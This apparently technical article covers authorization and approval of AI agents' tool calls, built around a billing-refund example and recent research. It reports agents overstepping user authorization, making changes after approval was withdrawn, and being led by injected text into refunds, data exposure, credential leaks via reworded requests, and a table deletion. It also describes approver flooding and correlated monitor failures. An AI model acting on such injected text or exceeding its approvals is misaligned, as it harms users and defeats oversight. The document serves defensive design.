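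*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for approval flaws, since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In 12, the agent executed something the approval did not cover, and in 5, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten.

The same call can have a different effect later, so matching arguments are not always enough. If someone changes a customer's address on file after Dana approves an email, the arguments of `send_email` still match but the email goes to the new address. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* measured this failure in 1,377 calls that models proposed in simulated systems. Approval of the tool, session or arguments let an unsafe, broader effect through in 7.8% of them. A wrapper that worked out the effect, showed it to the approver and checked it again just before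 execution let none through. The failure rate depends heavily on the tools, because those that look up a changeable reference gave many more opportunities for failure than those that take fixed values.

The facts behind an approval can change as well. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, which should invalidate the approval. For Dana's refund, the preconditions in the record let the server detect such a change. If a colleague refunds the second charge by hand while Dana is reading the prompt, `already_refunded` is no longer 0 and the server should refuse the call.

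The service that makes the change has to check, in the same step, that the approval still stands. Santos-Grueiro gave three models coding tasks in which someone withdrew the approval to publish before the agent published. All twelve unauthorized releases went through when the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, and none went through when it also checked the approval.

### Servers that change after approval

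The NSA's May 2026 guide lists poor approval workflows among MCP's weaknesses. A server that a user already trusts can often gain new abilities or reach new data without new approval, and the user may never find out. In one demonstration the guide describes, a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use. The client then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages, which it could reach through a different, trusted server.

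An approval that outlasts a single call is weaker because the server's operator can change the tool afterwards. If Dana chooses "Always allow" for a mail server's `search_threads`, her choice applies to whatever the operator later offers under that name. The client should cancel such choices whenever a pinned tool definition changes. Asking Dana to approve each call limits the damage further, because she sees what the client is about to send, though not what the server does with it afterwards.

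### How often people notice a harmful call

Users accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% acceptance rate for the company's coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reported 97%. A high rate alone is not a sign of carelessness, since most commands are safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do push back when a prompt gives them something to judge.

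Anthropic also measured attention directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the automated alternative it compared them with. Engineers guarding their own systems might do better, but they would need to do several times better for prompts to be a dependable control.

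Field data also support this, but less conclusively. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with all code. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

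Some users stop reviewing calls altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found 80 that involved automatic approval of every action. Some people had chosen this setting to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. The paper also found that 31 reports described prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

Technical expertise doesn't seem to help much. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. When the only warning came at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong. An alert that interrupted them at the suspicious output raised this to 25%. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants under every type of warning. The study tested whether people noticed deception in an agent's work, which is harder than judging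 a single call. Still, it suggests that the most useful knowledge for an approver is specific, such as what Dana remembers asking for.

### One harmful call in 2,000

Suppose a developer sees 100 approval prompts a day and one call in 2,000 is harmful. The developer would see a harmful call about once every 20 working days. If they stopped 13.6% of harmful calls, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop one about every 147 working days. At the late-session rate of 5%, they would stop one every 400 working days.

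Reading 100 prompts a day carefully takes 55 minutes at 33 seconds each, the median for the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study. That comes to more than 18 hours of reading for each harmful call that appears. Few employers would give an approver that much time, and an approver whose manager counts completed tasks has a reason not to take it.

An attacker can also deliberately increase the number of prompts. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, a compromised agent flooded a modelled human approver with requests and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even though the system limited floods. The remedy is to send people fewer prompts and decide routine cases without asking them.

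### Who should approve

| Approver | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Knows what the user asked for | Gets tired, and may lack authority over the resource |
| The resource owner | Knows the rules and the consequences | Doesn't know what the user wanted, and may be slow |
| Two people | One dishonest or careless person cannot act alone | Doubles the work, and each may rely on the other |
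| Fixed policy | Decides instantly and never tires | Can check only what the company has written down |
| A second model | Can interpret loosely worded requests at high volume | May make the same mistake as the agent |

For an ordinary refund, Dana is the best approver because the open question is what Dana wanted. For a $3,000 refund, someone must also decide whether the company should pay, so the approver should be a supervisor with authority over that amount. The supervisor should see Dana's request as well as the call.

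Two-person approval makes sense for rare, large or irreversible actions, where the main worry is one person's dishonesty or haste. It is a poor remedy for reviewer fatigue. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of harmful calls and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch only about 25%.

A fixed policy is enough to decide on refunds that the processor's records support, but not on a goodwill refund, because nothing outside the conversation records whether Dana wanted one.

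### When a second model is not an independent check

A second model adds little if it fails on the same calls as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept something false as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, five times as many.

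Choosing a second model from another developer may do little to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on factual claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models were judging fixed claims, not tool calls, but the formula applies to both, and it suggests choosing the second model primarily for its accuracy.

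Two models can also fail together because they read the same text, such as a customer's note on an invoice. Anthropic's automatic approver for Claude Code therefore receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results, where injected text usually arrives, and the agent's messages, which might lead the approver to a bad decision. Including both made the approver worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

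*Shall We Approve?* (2026) instead gives its approver, also for coding agents, the interaction history with shortened tool outputs and a report of what the command did when it ran. It instructs the approver to treat all of this as evidence and never as orders. This approver has more information about the command's effect, but its safety depends on a model following that instruction. For refunds, a company could combine the two approaches by giving the approver Dana's words, the exact call and the processor's record of charges, and leaving out customers' notes.

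In Anthropic's first evaluation, its approver mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but treated the user's words as permission for more than they covered. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the code's history. An approver could make the same mistake with "Sort out the double charges for Acme".

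In the August experiment, the approver model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), while the testers caught 13.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed (5%), so adding a tired human reviewer would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. Anthropic nevertheless advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Which billing calls need approval

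A prompt is worth its cost when

h × c × L > t,

where h is the share of prompted calls that are harmful, c is the share of those that the approver catches, L is the loss from one, and t is the cost of the approver's time. With h at 1 in 2,000, c at 13.6% and 33 seconds of work at $30 an hour, the loss has to exceed about $4,000. A prompt for every $50 refund is nowhere near worthwhile at those rates.

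Filtering out routine calls first would lower the break-even loss. A filter with Anthropic's 0.4% false alarm rate would stop about eight harmless calls in 2,000, plus the harmful one if the filter caught it. If a person reviewed only those nine calls, the break-even loss would be about $18. These rates come from different studies, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they support an arrangement that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes. Fixed rules first refuse dangerous actions, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The framework sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

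For the billing assistant, the rule could be:

| Call | Can the company undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `search_customer` or `read_invoice` | It changes nothing | Policy allows it for one customer per conversation |
| `send_email` with a standard message and that customer's invoice | No, but it can do little harm | Policy allows it to the address on file |
| `send_email` with text the model wrote | No | Dana approves the full text and the address |
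| `issue_refund` up to $50, when Dana's request and the charges match | Only by charging the customer again | Policy allows it |
| Any other `issue_refund` up to $50 | Only by charging the customer again | Dana approves the invoice, customer and amount |
| `issue_refund` above $50 | Only by charging the customer again | The server refuses, and an employee enters it by hand |
| `delete_account` | Perhaps not | The assistant doesn't have the tool |

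If policy settles 700 of the 1,000 monthly refunds, each of the 60 employees who issue refunds will get about five prompts a month for the other 300. At 33 seconds each, answering all 300 prompts takes less than three hours. If the company later lets the assistant handle larger refunds, Dana could approve those up to Dana's limit of $100, and a supervisor could approve those above it.

The server should apply these thresholds to running totals as well as single calls, as it does with the daily refund limit.

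## Checking each call before it runs

To decide 700 refunds a month by policy, without asking anyone, the billing server has to judge each call from facts it can check. A valid token shows only that the authorization server issued it for Dana and the assistant, that it works at the billing server, and that it covers refunds. It would show the same things if a customer's note, rather than Dana, had triggered the refund.

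Many platforms check little more than whether the agent may use a function. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service for running agents, every call goes through a permission check, but according to Surapani and colleagues, it covers only whether the agent's role may use that function, regardless of the user or the task. They recommend a separate decision on each call, made outside the model, with the model's output as one input.

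### What the decision depends on

| Input | In Dana's refund | Where the billing server gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chain | Dana, through the billing assistant | The token |
| Operation | Issue a refund | The tool's name in the request |
| Object | Invoice 2041 | The request, checked against the billing database |
| Arguments | $40 | The request, checked against the processor's records |
| Delegated scope | `refunds:write` | The token |
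| Time | Before the token expires, with the second charge not yet refunded | Its own clock and the processor's records |
| Earlier calls | No refunds for Dana today | Its own ledger |
| Origin of the data that prompted the call | Dana's message | The client |

Surapani and colleagues give a similar list. Earlier calls matter because permitted steps can be harmful in combination, as in the GitHub leak.

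The origin of the data is the hardest input to obtain, because the conversation stays with the client. The client has to send Dana's exact words with the call, in a field the model can't write to.

### A rule for refunds

A rule that lets the billing server issue a refund without asking Dana could read:

```text
allow issue_refund if
    the user belongs to "refund-staff"
    and the actor is "billing-assistant"
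    and the token is unexpired and includes refunds:write
    and the user's message names the invoice
    and the processor shows two equal charges on the invoice
    and 0 < amount <= min(50, charge - already_refunded)
    and amount + refunded_today(user) <= 150
otherwise refuse
```

Suppose Dana asks for a refund of the second charge on invoice 2041, and a note on that invoice contains an instruction to refund invoice 1987 as well. Both invoices belong to Acme, so the limit of one customer per conversation wouldn't block the refund of invoice 1987.

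| Condition | $40 on invoice 2041 | $45 on invoice 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana may issue refunds through the assistant | Yes | Yes |
| The token is valid for refunds | Yes | Yes |
| Dana's message names the invoice | Yes | No |
| The processor shows two equal charges | Yes | No, only one |
| The amount is within the limit for the invoice | 40 ≤ min(50, 40 − 0) | 45 ≤ min(50, 45 − 0) |
| The daily total is within $150 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 + 45 = 85 |
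| Result | Allowed | Refused |

The server refuses the second call without having to recognise the note as an attack. It can return the reason to the client, which may then show Dana the exact refund to approve or reject.

The rule can allow a call that the user didn't ask for. If Dana asks only when invoice 2041 is due, but a note on the invoice requests a refund, a call to issue that refund meets every condition. Acme would then get money that the company does owe it, without Dana having requested the refund.

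Security engineers call this kind of rule attribute-based because it uses attributes of the user, the object and the request, not just a role, to allow or block each call. It blocks the use of excess permissions, so security no longer depends on people leaving them unused.

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules that covered the tool, the object, the arguments and the order of calls. The rules let every legitimate task through and blocked five of six kinds of misuse, missing a request whose meaning changed while it was streaming. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and used only four kinds of legitimate task, so the test shows that such rules needn't obstruct ordinary work, but not how well they would stop a determined attacker.

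### Policies written from the user's request

A policy can also come from the user's request. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), Progent generates a least-privilege policy from the request and enforces it on later tool calls. If Dana asks when invoice 2041 is due, the policy could allow the assistant only to read that invoice. That would fix the weakness in the refund rule, because the company would no longer have to treat the agent's stated reason as evidence of purpose.

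Writing a policy beforehand works less well when the user doesn't yet know what the task involves. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user tells the agent to handle the caterer's requests and pay from the team account. A policy written before the agent reads the email will be too narrow to finish the job or too broad to be safe. Progent therefore updates its policy as tool results arrive, but an injected instruction can then widen the policy.

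Trident, the system that the paper introduces, handles new facts without letting the email change the rules:

1. An administrator writes a company-wide policy, with templates that have blanks in them. One template permits a single payment of at most $5,000 to an account from the company's vendor records.
2. A model selects templates and narrows the policy for the task. It receives the user's request, the company-wide policy and the tool definitions, but no emails or tool results.
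3. The agent looks up the caterer in the vendor records, and ordinary software copies the account number from there into the template.
4. The same software checks each call. It refuses anything outside the company-wide policy, and sends a call that only the task's policy excludes to the user.

An injected line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed fails at step 4 because the new account number didn't come from the vendor records. But the amount comes from the email, so an inflated invoice for up to $5,000 would succeed.

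### Tracking where data came from

A policy for the task doesn't separate a value that the user supplied from one that a stranger wrote. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds this distinction. For Dana's refund it would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads Dana's request, but no invoices or notes, and writes a short program that reads invoice 2041, finds the second charge and refunds it.
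2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the planning model never reads its answer.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might accept an amount from the processor's records but refuse one from a note.

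*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that the labels are necessary because keeping the two models apart stops a note from adding a step to the plan, but not from changing a value that an existing step uses, such as an email address. With both protections, the system no longer relies on a session having a single source of instructions.

The FIDES system also labels data and hides untrusted values from the planning model. It has an option to prompt the user about calls that break its policy.

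Trident's planning model can learn a little from untrusted text, through questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A question with k possible answers costs log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no question costs 1 bit and asking which of three vendors sent an email costs about 1.58. Some reports that an action succeeded or failed cost another bit. If the administrator allows β bits for answers and σ for these reports, an attacker can choose among at most

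2^(β + σ)

different sequences of actions, other things being equal. At zero, nothing in the email can change the plan.

*Trident* proves this limit, but it is loose in practice. The median run on the paper's harder benchmark used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for reports, and 24 bits allow about 16.8 million sequences. Even one bit can be enough to choose a harmful call that the policy permits. The tests set the budgets too high to have any effect, so Trident's results came from hiding the text, its policies and user review.

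The paper, which dates from November 2026, compares all these systems. AgentDojo is an established benchmark on which only 20 of 97 tasks depend on untrusted content. The paper's own benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks that all require reading such content, and in most of them the content affects what the agent should do. These are the results under attack for GPT-4.1, with every approval request granted:

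| System | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Progent | 64.0% | 4.6% | 35.4% | At least 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

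CaMeL stopped every attack but finished few of the harder tasks. In 574 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will fail fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should help where the quarantined model failed to extract a fact, which happened in another 377 runs. But they can't help when the plan depends on what an email says, because CaMeL has to complete the plan before any model reads the email.

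The ranking changes with the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, compared with 64.4% for Trident, though FIDES prompted the user more often. The researchers avoided the newest models, which resist many of the attacks in these benchmarks. Even Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence.

No ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command suggests that few offices have users this careful, so the figures in the table are probably closer to what a company would get. Trident also cost 3.8 times as much per run as Progent with GPT-4.1.

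The billing assistant probably doesn't need full tracking, because its five tools take few arguments and the billing server can look up most of the values itself. An assistant that reads email and decides what to do next needs it more.

### Limits on totals

The refund rule includes a daily limit on how much the assistant can refund for Dana. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls such a rule stateful because it depends on facts that change as calls go through. A stateless rule, such as a cap on each refund, depends only on the request.

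Stateful rules fail if the facts change between the check and the refund. Suppose Dana's total is $110 and two windows each request a $40 refund at the same moment. Both checks calculate a new total of $150, both refunds go through, and the total reaches $190. The billing server could prevent this by handling one refund at a time for the whole company, but then a refund waiting for someone's approval would delay everyone else's.

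MasuGate, the system in Peng's paper, protects only the facts that a rule uses. Dana's two refunds affect the same total, so the check on one must include the other, while a colleague's refund can proceed. The outcome must be the same as if the calls had run one at a time, each checked immediately before it took effect. If a refund is waiting for Dana's approval, the server can reserve $40 of the daily limit for it or check the limit again when Dana answers.

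Reservations also help when the server can't know in advance how much of a limit a call will use. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that, before a call starts, reserves the most it could use, then records what it actually used. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, the system counts the full reservation as used. Budgets in this system only limit how many otherwise permitted calls may run, and never authorize a call.

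An agent that passes work to another agent must also pass on part of its spending allowance. Under *Concordat* (2026), the second agent's allowance is subtracted from the first's, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version let an agent increase its own allowance by passing on a negative amount. The refund rule requires an amount above zero to prevent a similar problem.

Limits on totals remove the assumption that the caller works at human speed, and they also contain patient misuse that looks like ordinary work.

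There is less evidence about their effect on completed tasks. Peng tested MasuGate in a scripted purchasing workflow with no language model. No violations occurred with MasuGate, while two existing governance tools, in the configurations tested, allowed calls based on outdated totals. Santos-Grueiro measured a possible drawback of strict checking. When sixteen programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded in each round, because its change made the other fifteen requests out of date. Such conflicts may well arise when many agents share a department's budget, though agents would rarely refund the same invoice at once.

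### Permission that lapses before the call takes effect

Facts other than totals can also change after a check. While the agent is still preparing the call, an owner may withdraw an approval, or someone may edit the record it was based on. Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice, using eighteen tasks and five models. The models were told to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions stopped holding. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status.

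| Model | Unauthorized changes, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused some of the runs.)

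The stronger models obeyed notices almost every time, but most models made little use of the status tool. Agents couldn't detect some changes without a signal. Other changes were visible to an agent that reread the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of 14 such cases. So notices are worth sending, but they can't protect against a withdrawal that comes after the agent last checked.

The final check therefore has to be part of the write itself, as it does for a person's approval. Santos-Grueiro requires five things at that moment: the approval is still live, the facts behind it haven't changed, any earlier steps it depends on are complete, it matches the call exactly, and nobody has cancelled or replaced the task. All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose one approval is still live but covers an old version of a record, and another covered the current version until its owner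 withdrew it. A server that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both and make a change that no valid approval covers.

If a separate service keeps the approvals, the billing server can't lock both sets of records at once. Instead, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the billing server uses up when making the refund. The drawback is that withdrawing an approval may not take effect until the reservation expires. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the more general form of this check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

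The same study shows that a high task completion rate on a benchmark can include changes that were no longer authorized. On three tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an approval ended just before the agent was due to make the change. Four of the five models made the change every time and still received full marks, because the benchmark checks only the final state of the database.

### Whether the intended program receives the call

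Even a correct decision assumes that the call reaches the program the company meant to use. OAuth identifies a server by its address, and Ding and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish what is running there. The server's operator may have gone back to a version with a known flaw, or an undeclared proxy may be forwarding the calls elsewhere. Their system, ACLE-MCP, adds a check for risky calls:

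1. The software around the model sets limits for the call, including its tool, object and arguments, and the downstream services it may reach.
2. A verifier examines evidence of which program is running at the server and signs a dated result.
3. An issuer combines this result with the details of the OAuth token in a short-lived permit for the call. Only a client that holds the matching key can use it.
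4. A gate at the server, outside the application's control, checks the permit immediately before the tool's code runs.

ACLE-MCP blocked all six kinds of misuse in the test described above. A token alone blocked none, but ordinary rules on arguments blocked five, so a further test of 190 attacks is better evidence of what the new check adds. The complete system blocked all 190, but 30 succeeded without the verifier and the check of the running program. All 30 involved a compromised, replaced or mismatched program.

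The verifier's result has to be very recent. When the gate accepted results up to 50 milliseconds old, it caught every attack that changed the program after verification. With a 500-millisecond limit it caught 60%, and with a five-second limit it caught none. A check when the client first connects therefore does little to protect a call made an hour later.

The main tests simulated the tokens and the evidence about the running program, so they show that the design can work but don't establish that it is ready for use. For ordinary calls, 95th-percentile latency rose from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. The check would matter most for an outside server that handles sensitive data, if its operator agreed to install the gate. It wouldn't stop a refund triggered by prompt injection, because Ding and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope and don't try to infer what the user wants.

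### State handles

Because MCP no longer has sessions, a server tracks an unfinished refund between calls with a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that a handle is only a string in the conversation, so injected text can plant one or cause one to leak. Kale calls such a handle a valid credential, which is true only if the server accepts it from anyone.

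Model Context Protocol suggests tying each draft to its verified user with a key such as `<user_id>:<handle>`. If the billing server stores a draft as `dana:7f3a`, a colleague who presents `7f3a` gets an error, because the server looks under the colleague's own name. The server should also generate handles at random and may let them expire. Kale adds that long-running tasks also need an owner, since no session connects them to a user.

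This protects Dana's drafts from other people but not from Dana's own assistant. If Dana has drafts open for two customers, a note on one customer's invoice could contain the other draft's handle, and the assistant might confirm the wrong refund. The billing server should therefore store the customer and the exact refund with each draft, and apply the whole refund rule again when the assistant confirms it.

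### Where to put the check

| | In each tool server | In a gateway | In the downstream service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Each team writes its own rules, which may drift apart | One set of rules for every server | The same rules for every program that uses the service |
| Knowledge of the data | Good for the records it handles | Tool names, arguments and tokens, but usually no records | Best for its own records, but it may receive only a shared account's name |
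| If the check fails | Affects one server | May stop every tool or leave them all exposed | Affects one service |
| Routes around it | An agent with its own credential for the downstream service | Direct connections to a server, and local servers that use stdio | Few, unless another account has wider permissions |

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place a check. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but one close to the data is harder to bypass. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and an invitation contains an instruction to send salary details to an outside address. A gateway in front of the email service receives a call with a valid token and an outside recipient. Unless the call carries a record of where its contents came from, the gateway has to allow all outside email or refuse it all.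 Connecting the message to the invitation requires software that follows the whole task, but if a call bypasses that software, only the email service can stop it.

Kale wants gateways to inspect every request, because there is no longer a session to check at the start. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that a gateway isn't enough and that companies should enforce rules at the earliest point they can trust.

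The billing company can divide the checks between a gateway and the billing server. The gateway can check tokens and keep `delete_account` off the list for every client. The billing server should apply the refund rule, because it has access to the charge and refund records. The processor's $50 cap on the assistant's account still holds if the billing server has a bug. The company should also block direct connections to the billing server. The deletion at PocketOS bypassed Railway's MCP server, and the API behind it lacked the protection that would have helped.

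### Seven requirements, and the weakest of them

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for authorizing agents from a review of 89 sources. They rate ten families of mechanisms against them, and also a company that runs an MCP server with OAuth 2.1:

| Requirement | Best rating of any mechanism | MCP with OAuth 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every call traces back to a verified chain of principals | Substantial | Partial |
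| Delegation is explicit and limited | Substantial | Substantial |
| Authority only narrows as agents pass it on | Complete, within a narrow scope | None |
| The task limits what an agent may learn by combining tools | Partial | None |
| Permission ends with the task, and someone can withdraw it | Substantial | Substantial |
| An independent component checks each call | Complete, within a narrow scope | Substantial |
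| Records resist tampering and name the people responsible | Substantial | Partial |

Two authors assigned the ratings, and they initially disagreed on 9 of the 70 ratings for mechanisms. A rating of "complete" can also mislead. Sandboxing gets this rating for controlling what a program does to the machine it runs on, but that control can't establish whether Dana wanted a refund.

Protection is weakest against combining information from several tools. A personal assistant that may read a user's calendar, location, inbox and contacts can work out relationships that no single tool reveals, even though every call was permitted. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits such combinations to what the task requires.

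Systems that add up money don't fill this gap, because information can't be added up like refunds. What two documents reveal together depends on what they say and what the reader already knows. Trident's budgets come closest, but they measure how much an attacker's text can influence the agent, not how much information the agent gives away. *Trident* leaves a budget for the information each recipient receives to future work. For now, a company has to rely on cruder limits, such as allowing one customer per conversation or capping the records an assistant may open each day.

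### Wishes that the user never expressed

Every rule so far compares a call with something on record, such as Dana's message or the processor's list of charges. If the user's wish isn't on record, these rules have nothing to compare the call with. In *Trident*'s example "Do what Jane's email says", the user leaves every instruction to the email, and no policy can always separate what the user intended from what an attacker added. ReplanInject has only three tasks of this kind. With every approval request granted, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on them succeeded, depending on the model.

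The problem can occur without an attacker. Dana's request, "Sort out the double charges for Acme," doesn't specify an invoice or a period. Under the refund rule, the billing server would refuse every refund and the client would ask Dana about each one, which could mean dozens of prompts if the double charges go back four years. If the company loosened the rule to accept any double charge on Acme's account, the daily limit would stop the refunds at $150. Neither version of the rule can establish that Dana meant only this month, because Dana didn't say so in the request. Before making the first call, the assistant should ask Dana which months to include.

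## Recording, revoking and testing access

Some unwanted calls will comply with every access rule, such as calls that refund four years of double charges when Dana meant one month. The company then has to find out whose request led to the calls, which agent made them and under what grant. It may also have to revoke the agent's access before the agent makes more.

### What a log entry must contain

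Many tool servers keep too little to answer these questions. The NSA reported in May that MCP leaves audit requirements to each implementer, and that many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data. It recommends logging every call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Surapani and colleagues would add the user's instruction, the delegation chain at the time of the call, the policy decision and links to the data behind the call. An entry for Dana's refund could look like this:

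```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:14:32Z",
  "call_id": "c-58213",
  "user": "dana",
  "request": "Invoice 2041 was charged twice. Please refund the second charge.",
  "agent": {"id": "billing-assistant", "model": "name and exact version"},
  "grant": {"token_id": "t-9917", "issuer": "company-login",
            "scope": "refunds:write", "expires": "2026-12-07T10:15:30Z"},
  "call": {"tool": "issue_refund", "definition_hash": "41c0...",
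           "arguments": {"invoice_id": "2041", "amount": 40}},
  "read_before": ["c-58212 read_invoice 2041"],
  "decision": {"result": "allowed", "rule": "refund-rule-7", "approver": "policy",
               "facts": {"charges": [40, 40], "already_refunded": 0}},
  "result": {"status": "refunded", "processor_reference": "rf-3308"},
  "previous_entry": "9be2..."
}
```

| Question | Fields | Where the evidence comes from |
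|---|---|---|
| Who wanted this? | `user`, `request`, `approver` | The token for Dana's identity, the client for Dana's words |
| Which agent did it? | `agent` | The token for the agent's name, the client for the model version |
| Under what grant? | `grant`, `decision` | The token and the billing server's own rule |
| What happened? | `call`, `result` | The billing server and the payment processor |

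The log entry contains the token's ID rather than the token itself, because anyone who stole a log of working tokens could use them. The server should log refused calls in the same form, since a series of refusals may be the first sign of an injected instruction.

The `previous_entry` field is a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must also recompute every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could do that, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the billing server can't change.

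A complete log also collects customers' personal data in one place. The company can keep the full conversation in a separate store with fewer readers and a shorter retention period, and link the log to it through `call_id`.

### Why a recording doesn't explain a model's call

A recording of a human administrator's session shows what the person read and typed. An investigator can then ask whether they meant to take an action, such as deleting a table, which they usually know, although they may lie or forget.

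When an agent calls a tool, the client can save every word the model received, but this record doesn't show which of those words led to the call. If the model's input included the user's request, a customer's note and twenty tool descriptions, the record leaves them all as possible causes.

The downstream service's log records even less. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) set up a database tool server for read-only analysis but gave it an administrator's credential. Hostile text in the agent's context then led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database's audit log recorded an administrative operation by an authenticated account. The entry was accurate, but an investigator would have learned almost nothing from it.

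A signature can prove that the holder of a key signed something. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that a person understood and intended a particular effect, which remains an open problem when the person approves a general goal and a model works out the calls.

If investigators ask a model why it made a call, its explanation can be plausible but wrong, as at PocketOS, so it is useful only as a lead. If the explanation mentions a note on invoice 2041, for example, someone can read the note. The company also shouldn't take an apology as a sign that the model will act differently next time.

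Replaying the call gives better evidence than the model's own explanation. Suppose the investigators run the saved input 50 times against simulated tools, and the model requests the refund in 46 runs. They then remove the customer's note and run the input another 50 times, and the model requests the refund once. The note very probably caused the request. Replaying works only if the company saved the full input and the same model version is still available.

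Saved prompts can also reveal an attack that looks normal everywhere else. In Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, an agent behind one exposed server refused to show its cloud credentials, but revealed them when the request described the same step as validating a role. Wiz points out that the backend then receives an ordinary, authorized request, and that many deployments don't log prompts.

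### Why revoked access can keep working

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the tool server checks tokens. If it checks the token with the authorization server on each call, revocation takes effect from the next call. However, every call then needs an extra request, and the tool server has to refuse all calls while the authorization server is down.

With the second method, the token is self-contained: it includes its scopes and expiry time, signed by the issuer. The tool server checks the signature without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but the tool server will accept a revoked token until it expires. The billing server could combine the two methods by checking tokens itself for `read_invoice` and checking with the issuer before each refund.

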